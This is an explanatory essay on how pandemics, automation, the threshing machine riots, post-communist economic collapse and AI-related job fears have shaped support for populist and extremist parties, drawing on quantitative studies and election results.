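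The French elections are a poor test, because more than half of voters stayed at home and the National Rally ran in only a few hundred of about 35,000 municipalities. Mainstream candidates could have gained because other parties' supporters were more afraid to vote. Populists lost support overall, but the Twitter result could still be true if they lost less in the worst-hit regions. In May 2026, *Right-Wing Populism and the COVID-19 Shock* still described the effect of the pandemic on Western European populists as "an unresolved debate".

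### Why the AfD did not gain in 2021

Germany's AfD won 10.3% of the vote in the 2021 federal election, down from 12.6% in 2017, although anger at the pandemic restrictions had seemed likely to help it. Europeans widely accepted the restrictions at first, but discontent grew over the following weeks and Germans began to protest, according to FES (2021), a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats. By June 2020 the AfD was loudly demanding an end to the restrictions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank.

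The main reason is probably that most Germans supported the restrictions, so opposing them appealed only to a minority. The AfD also had to share that minority with dieBasis, a new party that grew out of the protests and won 1.4% of the vote. Immigration, the issue that had brought the AfD into parliament in 2017, had largely disappeared from the news.

The AfD also made mistakes. In early March 2020 it accused the government of doing too little against the virus, but it later reversed itself and campaigned for freedom. Its leaders spent much of 2020 fighting over the party's most radical faction, which the domestic intelligence agency had classified as extremist that March. Voters who were tired of Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats had a safe alternative in the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, Merkel's finance minister, who presented himself as her natural successor.

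Other far-right parties in opposition also campaigned against restrictions. Matteo Salvini, leader of Italy's League, at one point occupied parliament to demand "the restoration of full liberties", and the Dutch Party for Freedom and the Austrian Freedom Party (FPÖ) made similar demands. In Sweden, where the government imposed unusually few restrictions, the Sweden Democrats wanted stricter ones. These parties all opposed whatever their government was doing. In Hungary, the governing right-wing populists used the pandemic to expand their powers.

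### Rule by decree in Hungary and elsewhere

On March 30, 2020, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree for as long as the state of emergency lasted, with no end date. The law suspended by-elections and referendums. It also made spreading false information that hindered the response to the virus punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament could withdraw the powers at any time, but Orbán's Fidesz and its ally held two-thirds of the seats.

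Some of the decrees weakened Orbán's rivals. One halved political parties' public funding, which mattered most to opposition parties with few other sources of money. Another took vehicle tax revenue from local governments, after the opposition had won Budapest and several other cities in 2019. The government said it needed the money to fight the pandemic.

Parliament repealed the law in June 2020, but also created a "state of medical crisis", which the government could declare without parliament's approval. A new state of emergency began that November, and parliament kept extending the government's decree powers. In May 2022, about a week before those powers were due to expire, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of emergency in response to a war in a neighboring country. Orbán declared one the same day, citing the war in Ukraine.

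Hungary's decree powers outlasted the pandemic. But Fidesz could already pass any law it wanted, so the decrees mostly let it act faster and with less debate.

V-Dem tracked whether governments' pandemic measures violated democratic standards, for example by having no time limit, restricting the media or sidelining parliament. In 2021 it reported major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23 others, and major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. It found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths.

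This is compatible with Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding of more violations in democracies, because V-Dem judged governments by international norms, while Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether governments broke their own countries' emergency rules. An autocrat may have written those rules to allow almost anything.

Most democracies had lifted their restrictions by the end of 2022, and V-Dem judged that the pandemic's direct effect on the global level of democracy had been limited. In El Salvador, however, the damage to democracy lasted. Police held thousands of people in containment centers on accusations of breaking quarantine, and President Bukele ignored Supreme Court rulings against the practice. When his party took control of the legislature in May 2021, it immediately dismissed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber. Bukele's popularity had helped the party win the two-thirds majority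 it needed to replace them.

Leaders who wanted to limit freedoms would have met less public resistance than usual. Foa and colleagues report that in 2020, most people in Germany and Japan said they would support stopping people from discussing rumors about the virus on social media in a future pandemic.

### How long Czech voters remembered

The Czech Republic had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the European Union, with about 2,900 deaths per million people by October 2021, compared with 1,700 in the EU as a whole. The populist party ANO, led by the billionaire Andrej Babiš, governed in coalition with the Social Democrats. The extremist opposition parties were the Communists and the far-right SPD, which spread false theories about the pandemic.

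Bičáková and Jurajda (2024), in *COVID-19 and Political Preferences through Stages of the Pandemic*, used survey data from repeated interviews with the same people. They compared the 2017 votes of about 750 to 780 respondents with their voting intentions at three points in the pandemic, and with their reported votes in October 2021, when deaths had been near zero for about three months. They also had official figures on deaths and unemployment in each municipality.

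Effect on support, in percentage points (an asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero):

| Experience and party supported | Nov 2020 | Apr 2021 | Jun 2021 | Oct 2021 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More local deaths (one standard deviation): government | −1.0 | −4.4* | −3.4* | −1.5 |
| Death of a friend or relative: extremists | −8.6 | 7.7* | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| Recovery from severe COVID-19: government | −0.3 | 11.8* | 4.9 | 9.4* |

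After the worst waves, in April 2021, people who had lost a friend or relative to COVID-19 were almost 8 points more likely to support an extremist party. Only 10% of respondents had suffered such a loss, so this would have added about

0.10 × 7.7 ≈ 0.8 points

to the extremists' support. Most of the effect went to the Communists, who campaigned for free health care, and it had disappeared by June. People who had recovered from a severe case were still more likely to vote for the government in October, perhaps because they were grateful for their treatment.

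In official results from all 205 municipalities outside Prague, each percentage-point rise in unemployment since 2017 was associated with a gain of 0.6 points for the extremist parties. But in the areas where the respondents lived, unemployment in October 2021 was almost the same as four years earlier, so this effect can have added very little to the extremists' national vote.

The extremist parties' share of seats fell from 18.5% to 10% because the Communists dropped out of parliament. Babiš lost power to a coalition of mainstream parties. Bičáková and Jurajda point out that voters nationwide may still have punished the government for its overall record on the pandemic, an effect that their comparisons between towns and individuals would not detect.

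### The far right's later gains

In January 2022, the political scientist Roberto Foa said in a University of Cambridge press release that the pandemic had "severely blunted the rise of populism". That was a reasonable view at the time. The report by Foa and colleagues listed recent defeats of politicians it counted as populists, including Donald Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu, Babiš and the Chilean presidential candidate José Antonio Kast. All four have since won elections: Netanyahu in 2022, Trump in 2024, and Babiš and Kast in 2025. The report also predicted difficult elections for Bolsonaro, who lost narrowly in 2022, and for Orbán, who kept his two-thirds majority that year.

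The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller argues that distrust left over from the pandemic helped the far right. People who felt that governments and scientists had misled them about school closures or vaccines might later find it easier to believe a party that accuses the whole establishment of lying. If so, the pandemic could have helped the far right years after the restrictions ended, even though far-right parties gained little from them at the time.

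Asemota, Mellacher and Rossi (2025), in *Covid-19 and Right-wing Vote Share*, compared how much the right-wing vote changed between the 2019 and 2024 European elections in municipalities in Austria, Italy and Sweden. In Austria and Italy, where the FPÖ, the League and Brothers of Italy had opposed many pandemic measures as excessive, these parties did better in places with lower vaccination rates. In Sweden, where the Sweden Democrats had demanded stricter measures, vaccination rates made no significant difference.

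A low vaccination rate doesn't prove that the pandemic created distrust. People who already distrusted the authorities may have been both less willing to get vaccinated and more open to the far right when other issues came up. The Italian result also can't explain a national surge, because the combined vote share of the League and Brothers of Italy fell slightly, from about 41% in 2019 to about 38% in 2024.

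Parties can also create distrust. Mellacher (2020) found that after the FPÖ changed course during the pandemic and began to play down the threat of the virus, its voters' beliefs about the health risks diverged from those of other Austrians. Some of the distrust that later helped such parties may therefore have come from their own campaigns. The Swedish result fits this explanation well, since the Sweden Democrats had not run such a campaign.

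Other results from Asemota and colleagues suggest that economic hardship also mattered, but not everywhere. The right gained more in Austrian and Italian municipalities with higher unemployment after the pandemic, while in Sweden higher unemployment was associated with less support for the Sweden Democrats. In Italy the right did worse where more people had died. Voters there may have punished parties that had opposed precautions. But the first wave was deadliest in Lombardy, a League stronghold, where the party had more votes to lose when its support collapsed after 2019.

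### The AfD's rise after 2022

The AfD doubled its share of the vote to 20.8% in the federal election of February 2025. In Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state where it has long been strong, its share fell from 24.3% in 2016 to 20.8% in June 2021, after more than a year of pandemic restrictions. It then rose to about 44% in September 2026.

The timing suggests that the pandemic was not the main cause of the AfD's rise. In the winter of 2021–22, Germany had strict rules for unvaccinated people and large weekly protests, and parliament was preparing to debate compulsory vaccination. Yet the AfD stayed at roughly 10% to 12% in national polls. It passed 20% only in the summer of 2023, after almost all the restrictions had ended.

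By then, German voters had other grievances. Consumer prices rose by about 7% in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. First-time asylum applications more than doubled, from about 148,000 in 2021 to about 329,000 in 2023, and around a million Ukrainians arrived as well. In the months before the 2025 election, deadly attacks by men who had come to Germany as asylum seekers kept immigration in the news.

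Inflation alone probably can't explain the AfD's gain of more than 10 points, since Federle and colleagues found a far smaller effect, even for a large inflation surprise. Immigration is a more promising explanation because it is the party's main issue, and the AfD's support fell when the issue faded in 2020 and rose when it returned.

Voters were also angry with the government. Scholz's three-party coalition, which took office in December 2021, quarreled in public over heating rules and the budget before collapsing in November 2024. Together, its parties lost almost 20 percentage points in the 2025 election. Governing parties in most rich democracies lost votes in the elections of 2024, but the far right was not always the main beneficiary. In Britain, for example, Labour defeated the Conservatives in a landslide, although the right-wing populist party Reform UK won 14% of the vote.

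In Germany, the AfD gained more than 10 points, while the Christian Democrats, the largest opposition party, gained only about 4. Anger with the government doesn't explain this difference, but Müller's argument might help. The Christian Democrats had led the federal government for most of the pandemic, and the other established parties had helped enforce the restrictions in the states, so voters who blamed all of them had few other parties to choose from. But the Christian Democrats had been in charge when large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015, so voters angry about immigration also had a reason to avoid them.

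Distrust could also leave votes unchanged until another grievance arises, much as First World War deaths seem to have created nationalist voters whom the Nazis won over more than a decade later. But this idea would fit almost any later rise of the far right. A better test would follow the same people from before 2020 and check whether those who lost trust during the pandemic were more likely to switch to the AfD afterward.

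### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza struck Germany in the last months of the First World War, when the country was close to defeat and revolution. In *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany*, Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024) compared election results from 1893 to 1933 in constituencies with more and fewer excess deaths from the disease. They found a lasting shift toward left-wing parties where influenza mortality was higher. The left gained 8.1 percent in harder-hit regions compared with elections before the pandemic, according to the University of Passau's *How the Spanish flu influenced voting behaviour in the Weimar Republic*.

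Bauernschuster and colleagues think the disease made public health matter more to voters, who then rewarded parties that seemed competent in that area. Their results don't support the idea that the pandemic drove people to extremist parties, or that voters were punishing incumbents or reacting to economic hardship.

Blickle's *Pandemics Change Cities* found that German cities with more influenza deaths later spent less per person, especially on services that young people used, and gave extremist parties a larger share of the vote in 1932 and 1933. The link between influenza deaths and extremist voting remained after adjusting for city spending, demographics and population changes due to the war.

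Bauernschuster and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause than Blickle because they tracked the same constituencies from long before the pandemic. Blickle relates deaths in 1918–1920 to votes more than a decade later, after hyperinflation, a banking crisis and mass unemployment, any of which could have hit the same cities harder for reasons unrelated to the deaths. The leftward shift that Bauernschuster and colleagues describe resembles the reaction of bereaved Czechs in April 2021, who turned mainly to a party that promised free health care, although the Czech effect was gone within two months.

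## Industrial Britain and Eastern Europe after communism

Some disruptions, unlike a recession or an epidemic, permanently destroy the way many people earn a living. Machines did this to English farm laborers in the early nineteenth century, and the end of central planning did it to workers across Eastern Europe after 1989. The English laborers, who had no vote, rioted, while East Europeans mostly voted out one government after another.

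### The Luddites and Captain Swing

From 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands and North smashed machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. They called themselves followers of a mythical General Ludd. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops, and the movement faded within a few years. The Luddites won neither protection from the machines nor the vote.

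The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after the fictitious Captain Swing, whose signature appeared on many threatening letters. Farm laborers burned haystacks, demanded money and destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. The riots included more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

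A bad harvest and the loss of common land also made laborers poorer. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses data on 9,674 parishes to examine how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth located machines through farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, such as those for farms that came with a thresher. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the rest.

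Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and it grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about 0.037 fewer recorded machines on average than parishes with none, and about 0.206 fewer riots. If machines explain the whole difference in riots, each recorded machine caused

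0.206 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 5.6 riots,

or about 6.5 after adjusting for other characteristics of the parishes. Soil had made no difference to unrest before 1830, which supports this reasoning.

The figure is high partly because the records miss most machines. Advertisements for threshers appear in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them. Even so, an effect of 6.5 would imply about 0.4 machine-related riots in the average parish, which had only 0.31 riots of any kind. The estimate is also imprecise, and wheat-growing parishes may have had other grievances. The evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence on how much they caused.

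The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, probably because laborers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to them.

The army put down the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out, and sent nearly 500 convicts to Australia.

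### How the riots affected the Reform Act

At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830. Some nearly deserted villages elected two members of Parliament, while Manchester and Birmingham elected none. The Whigs, who formed a government that November, wanted to give seats to the growing cities and votes to more property owners. The Tories opposed any reform. The general election of April to June 1831 was in effect a referendum on the Whigs' reform bill.

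Most of the riots took place between this election and the previous one, held in the summer of 1830. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. After adjusting for the Whigs' earlier strength, they found that each additional riot raised the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect, and riots after the 1830 election did not predict how well the Whigs had done in it. Aidt and Franck think property owners who saw the violence themselves came to fear a revolution and hoped a limited reform would prevent one.

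The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the riots added about

9.5 × 0.47 ≈ 4.5 points

to the Whigs' share of seats, which rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. That is a third of the rise, although Aidt and Franck put it at about half. They also made a larger estimate. Because the riots had spread along the roads from Kent, they used each constituency's distance from the first riots to predict how many it would have. By this method each riot added 2.5 points, which would account for more than the entire rise.

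In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that the two estimates differ because Aidt and Franck ignored how the riots' effect varied from place to place. Saiegh concludes that the historical evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs.

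Aidt and Franck's conclusion that the Whigs needed the riots to win a majority depends on the larger, disputed estimate. In July 1831 the new House of Commons backed reform by 367 votes to 231. On the smaller estimate, the riots had won the Whigs about 22 of England's 489 seats. If the Tories had won those seats instead, the majority for reform would have fallen from 136 to 92, and reform would still have passed.

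Peaceful pressure seems to have mattered at least as much. The previous House of Commons had approved the bill in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, found that petitions and public meetings influenced members' votes more than urban violence did, and that rural violence near their constituencies had no effect. Some members also voted for reform because they expected to benefit from it.

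The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn but gave way in 1832, after unrest in the industrial towns and a promise from the king to create new lords if necessary. The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population.

Machines caused unrest among farm laborers, which probably helped to widen the vote. The Whig government that passed the reform had also crushed the riots, so frightened property owners could support reform without giving up public order. Farm laborers still could not vote, however, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

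There is some evidence of a similar pattern outside Britain. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution in one European country was associated with 75% higher odds of suffrage reform in its neighbors.

### The collapse after 1989

After communism collapsed, output fell in all 25 former communist countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, by more than 40% on average before recovery began. Official figures range from a 13% fall in the Czech Republic to 77% in Georgia, which also had a civil war. These figures probably exaggerate the damage, because communist planners had counted goods nobody wanted and new private firms hid some of their sales. But by comparison, the German economy shrank by only about 16% in the three years before Hitler came to power.

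In Russia, an extremist party gained support almost immediately. Vladimir Zhirinovsky's Liberal Democratic Party, which was fiercely nationalist despite its name, came first in the party-list vote of December 1993 with about 23%. Voters had been through two years of extreme inflation, and President Boris Yeltsin had sent tanks against the previous parliament that October. The party gained little power, since it won few district seats and a new constitution gave most authority to the president. Its share of the vote halved in 1995, when the Communists came first.

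In some other countries, voters turned to a mainstream opposition. Former communists who had accepted democracy and a market economy returned to office in Lithuania in 1992, Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994. Lithuania's economy officially shrank at least as much as Russia's, so the depth of the slump does not explain the difference. Belarus elected an anti-corruption outsider, Alexander Lukashenko, in 1994, and he soon made himself a dictator. In Yugoslavia, nationalist leaders took the country into war.

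### What happens when voters run out of alternatives

Bochsler and Hänni (2024) point out in *Who benefits from the retrospective vote* that theories of economic voting tend to assume the established opposition gains when voters punish a government. This was true in Eastern Europe for about a decade.

In *Throwing out the Bums*, Pop-Eleches (2010) studied support for "unorthodox" parties in 76 parliamentary elections held in 14 formerly communist Eastern European countries between 1990 and 2006. Unorthodox parties are those unlike the moderate, program-based parties of Western Europe. They include the radical left, nationalists, and centrist populists, who avoid ideology and rely on a prominent leader.

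Voters punished governments throughout this period. At first they could do so by choosing a mainstream party that had not yet governed. Once both the reformed communists and the center-right had governed and disappointed voters, the remaining untried parties were mostly extremists or newcomers. Unorthodox parties gained in these later elections, but only where the governing parties lost about 14 percentage points or more. In earlier elections, heavy government losses had not helped unorthodox parties.

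Surveys from twelve of the elections show the same shift, especially among disaffected voters. The table gives the percentage of each group that voted for unorthodox parties.

| Voters | Before both camps had governed | After both camps had governed |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| Not close to any party | 5.2 | 23.7 |
| Think it makes no difference who governs | 7.2 | 22.6 |
| Dissatisfied with democracy | 9.7 | 27.2 |

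At most four of the twelve elections belong in the first column, so some of the contrast could reflect differences between countries.

In Romania, ex-communists governed until 1996, followed by a center-right coalition until 2000. In that year's election the coalition lost all its seats, and the extreme-nationalist Greater Romania Party rose from under 5% of the vote to about 20%, but even there more voters returned to the ex-communists. In Bulgaria, the winner in 2001 was a centrist party that the former king had founded a few months earlier.

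Bulgaria was closer to the general pattern. Centrist populists were the main winners in these later elections, and Pop-Eleches found only marginal evidence that the combined vote for the radical left and extreme nationalists rose. Extreme nationalists alone did no better than before. Hanley and Sikk describe a wave of successful new parties in the region that combined mainstream policies with fierce attacks on the establishment.

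An experiment in Bulgaria in 2008 suggests why extremists did not gain more. Pop-Eleches asked people to imagine that their favorite party was in government, that the media had accused its ministers of corruption or incompetence, and that a new party promised to clean up politics. When the new party's leader supported further integration with the European Union, as most Bulgarians did, 18.8% of likely voters said they would switch to it. When the leader criticized integration, only 8.3% did. Many protest voters apparently want a new party but would rather avoid a radical one. But a new party may radicalize after winning support, as Pop-Eleches thinks Poland's Law and Justice party did from 2005.

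Unorthodox parties also surged while most of these economies were recovering. Higher inflation and unemployment were associated with more votes for nationalists, but economic conditions did not consistently explain support for unorthodox parties as a whole. A slump can therefore help extremists years later by discrediting the mainstream parties, even if few people vote for extremists during the slump.

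Hungary in 2010 only partly fits this account. The far-right Jobbik surged after both main camps had governed, but most voters who rejected the Socialists went back to Fidesz, which had been in office from 1998 to 2002.

### Why the English rioted and East Europeans voted

Eastern Europe's shock after communism was faster and wider than the one threshing machines caused in England. English farmers adopted the machines over several decades, although a laborer could lose a winter's work as soon as the local farmer bought one. Speed and depth alone don't explain revolt, because most Eastern Europeans did not riot. There were exceptions, such as the Romanian miners who forced out a prime minister in 1991.

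Safety nets may be part of the reason. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. English parishes paid poor relief, but the system was under strain by 1830. Poland and Hungary let many workers retire early on a pension, while Russia often paid pensions and wages months late. These cases fit Voth's view, but the evidence is thin. Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test whether discontent with poor relief contributed to the riots, and Poland and Hungary differed from Russia in many other ways.

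The right to vote probably mattered more. Pop-Eleches argues that regular chances to remove a government made popular revolts less likely in Eastern Europe. English laborers in 1831 had no such chance. But the vote also lets extremists turn anger into seats, which nobody could have done with the laborers' anger.

How voters act on their anger seems to depend on whether they have a credible opposition. Britain had the Whigs, and Poland and Hungary had reformed communists, much as Sweden and the United States in the 1930s had democratic oppositions that promised to act. Russia in 1993 had no strong moderate opposition to Yeltsin's reformers. Pop-Eleches left Russia out of his study because its president was so powerful, but its early extremist surge fits his reasoning. Russian voters may have lacked a mainstream alternative from the start, whereas Romanians ran out of alternatives after trying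 them.

This explanation rests on a handful of countries, and it is easy to decide after an election that the opposition was not credible. The English case is also a poor guide to modern elections, because people who lose work can now vote. The voters of 1831 were mostly reacting to the anger of people who had lost work.

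## Workplace automation, AI and voting

Unlike the English farm laborers who lost work to threshing machines, factory workers who lose work to robots can vote. In the United States and Western Europe, the places and people most exposed to industrial robots have moved toward Donald Trump and radical-right parties. AI threatens a different group, educated office workers, and there is much less evidence on how they vote when they fear for their jobs.

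### Robots and the 2016 American election

Industrial robots weld, pack and assemble goods without a human operator. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that each extra robot in an American local labor market reduced employment there by about six jobs. In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen examined whether robots also changed how people voted.

Robot counts exist for whole industries but not for counties. Frey and colleagues therefore estimated each area's exposure from its mix of jobs, much as Colantone and Stanig did for Chinese imports:

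exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry) × (national increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Suppose carmakers added 10 robots per 1,000 workers between 2011 and 2015, and no other industry added any. An area with 10% of its workers in car factories would score 0.10 × 10 = 1, and an area with 1% would score 0.1.

Exposed areas were also more rural and had fewer graduates, which could explain their votes. After adjusting for such differences and comparing only counties in the same state, Frey and colleagues found that each unit of exposure was associated with an extra gain of 0.5 percentage points in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. Their preferred estimate, 1.3 points, uses each area's industries in 1980, which recent local shocks can't have influenced. By that estimate, the area with more car workers in the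 example would have swung to Trump by an extra 0.9 × 1.3 ≈ 1.2 points.

The researchers also replaced American robot adoption with adoption in ten European countries, to rule out causes peculiar to American industry. But with all the adjustments included, European adoption barely predicted American exposure. The resulting estimate was 6.8 points, with a standard error of 5.9, so this check adds little.

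Frey and colleagues then calculated how the election would have gone if exposure had risen less. The table gives Trump's percentage-point lead over Hillary Clinton in three close states. A negative number means Clinton would have won the state.

| State | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
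| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

In the last column, Clinton wins the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260, but only because she leads by 0.01 points in Pennsylvania. If the effect of each unit of exposure had been 0.5 points instead of 1.3, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton, and Trump would still have become president. The calculation also assumes that fewer robots would have changed nothing else, although factories without them might have lost more business to foreign competitors.

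The adoption of robots probably increased Trump's vote in some industrial areas, but the claim that it decided the election is weak. A single election also can't show whether these voters wanted Trump in particular or just wanted to remove the party in the White House.

Robots could affect people's votes even if voters did not blame them. Trump barely mentioned technology during the campaign. In a 2014 survey of Americans of prime working age who were out of work but able to work, 35% said technology replacing jobs was one reason, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. A candidate who talked about trade could appeal to both groups.

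### Robots and the radical right in Europe

In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They measured regional exposure in a similar way, and predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in the other countries. They did this because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties, so a simple comparison could hide part of the effect. Unlike in the American study, adoption abroad predicted adoption at home very well.

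A one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to automation raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, a large effect given that these parties averaged only 5.7%. Left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes.

Regional averages can hide what happens to particular workers, and a person's current job can be a misleading guide to how robots have affected them. Someone who lost a job in a car factory and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would seem to be safe from robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) instead estimates which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread, given their age, sex, education and region. It combines these probabilities with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with the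 growth in robots nationwide.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, the researchers' employer. Average support in the sample was around 5%.

The weakness of this measure is that age, sex and education also affect voting for reasons unrelated to robots. Men with little education might have favored the radical right anyway. The result holds after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. In the 2019 version, adjusting for social class and values reduced the effect by about a quarter. Education could explain some of the remaining effect.

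People in jobs at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution, so it is not obvious why these voters turned right. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of redistribution became less believable after the financial crisis, and that automation weakened the unions that had tied factory workers to the left. They also cite an experiment in which participants choosing whom to lay off dismissed more immigrants when the company was automating than when it was merely restructuring. Worry about machines can apparently increase hostility to immigrants, which helps the radical right even if it has no policy on automation.

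Automation can also change a region's politics by changing who works there. In German regions that invested more in robots or computers, new service and professional jobs outnumbered the factory and routine jobs that were lost. People in the new jobs tend to support progressive mainstream parties. A region's overall support for the radical right can therefore fall even as its displaced workers become more likely to vote for it.

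### Losing a job or losing status

Many people in routine jobs, such as bookkeeping or assembly work, keep them until they retire. The number of these jobs shrinks mainly because fewer young people enter them. Researchers can therefore distinguish people who fear decline from people who have lost their jobs.

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and concluded that a sense of losing social status drove support for right-wing populists, rather than unemployment or acute hardship. Workers who kept routine jobs were drawn to nostalgic, socially conservative politics, whereas those who lost their jobs had more economic demands. In an earlier version of the study, Kurer reported that support for these parties faded once people left routine work, whether they ended up better or worse off.

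Weimar Germany had a similar pattern, since the Nazis did better among struggling shopkeepers and artisans than among the unemployed.

The European robot studies fit both explanations. People more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to say their household income was not enough, so some of them had suffered material losses. But Anelli and colleagues found similar effects on voting when they measured exposure by people's current occupations and left out people without jobs. Robots therefore seem to affect the votes of people who are still employed.

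Traditional welfare policy may do more to stop right-wing populists than Kurer suggests. Kurer argues that it may do little because it helps people after they lose a job. But in Fetzer's study, British tenants and benefit claimants moved toward UKIP after losing money, which suggests that protecting their incomes would have kept some of them from switching. Status and money are also hard to separate, since a pay cut can reduce both.

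### Workers who gain from technology

Most workers do not lose from automation. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 as their industries invested in computers and software. An extra £1,000 of this equipment per worker raised a graduate's net pay by about £0.40 an hour, or £768 a year, and lowered the pay of workers without qualifications by about £0.16 an hour.

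The same investment made highly educated workers about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservatives, and made graduates 0.64 points more likely to vote. Highly educated workers also became more likely to support whichever party was in government. Their shift toward the Conservatives appeared only after the party took office in 2010, so much of it may have come from voters rewarding the governing party for good times.

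There was some evidence that workers without qualifications moved toward UKIP, but the survey recorded support for the party only from 2013. The main results may also understate the anger of those whom technology hurt most, because they leave out people who lost a job and didn't find another.

Gallego and colleagues estimate that people with a degree or other higher qualification, who clearly gained, made up 39% of the sample in 2015, while clear losers made up about 20%. The established parties may therefore have gained more voters than they lost because of computers, which could also have pushed winners and losers further apart.

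### What AI could change

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do some of the work that allowed graduates to benefit from earlier technology. If it lowers their pay or closes off their careers, established parties could lose some of their most contented supporters.

Many graduates already worry that AI and related technologies will replace them. In a survey of 25 countries, this fear was strongly linked to working in finance or IT. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, asks whether graduates who feel vulnerable turn to right-wing populists, as less educated workers have. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, list Knotz's article among studies that link the risk of automation to support for the radical right.

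However, in data on voting in 15 European countries, people who thought automation threatened their own jobs were more likely to support left-wing parties and less likely to support the populist right. People who worried about automation's effects on society as a whole were more likely to support populists. These are only correlations, and left-wing voters may be quicker to see their own jobs as insecure.

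This difference could help explain why robots seemed to benefit the right. The robot studies estimate people's exposure from their backgrounds, whether or not they feel threatened. A worker who knows a machine might take their job may want a stronger safety net, while one whose town is declining for unclear reasons may be more open to blaming immigrants or the elite. If so, AI might help the left more than robots did, because the threat is visible and widely discussed. But nobody has yet tested this against election results.

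Graduates may also react strongly to disappointment. *Disappointed Expectations* (Kurer and van Staalduinen, 2022) examines the political effects of a gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reached as adults. A law graduate who can't find work as a lawyer could feel that gap keenly while still earning more than most factory workers. But educated voters tend to be more liberal on immigration, which makes the radical right less appealing to them.

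### Which parties have taken up AI and jobs

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide. In Europe, green and left-wing members of parliament demanded protections for workers managed by algorithms, including a right to an explanation and to human oversight.

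Chueri and Törnberg analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to pick out 5,317 speeches that discussed AI or automation in relation to work, and to classify what each one said. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's judgment of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's about 98% of the time.

Few speeches mention AI. It came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026, while the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

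Among speeches with a clear view of what AI means for work, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat. Greens leaned the same way, but less strongly. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties all described AI as an opportunity in roughly 80% to 86% of their speeches, and as a threat in only about a third. (A speech could do both.)

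The radical right has therefore not campaigned in parliament as the defender of workers against AI, even though its voters include people exposed to automation. Chueri and Törnberg think it fits AI into its existing rhetoric about national strength and the danger of falling behind. Governing parties were also more positive about AI than opposition parties of the same type.

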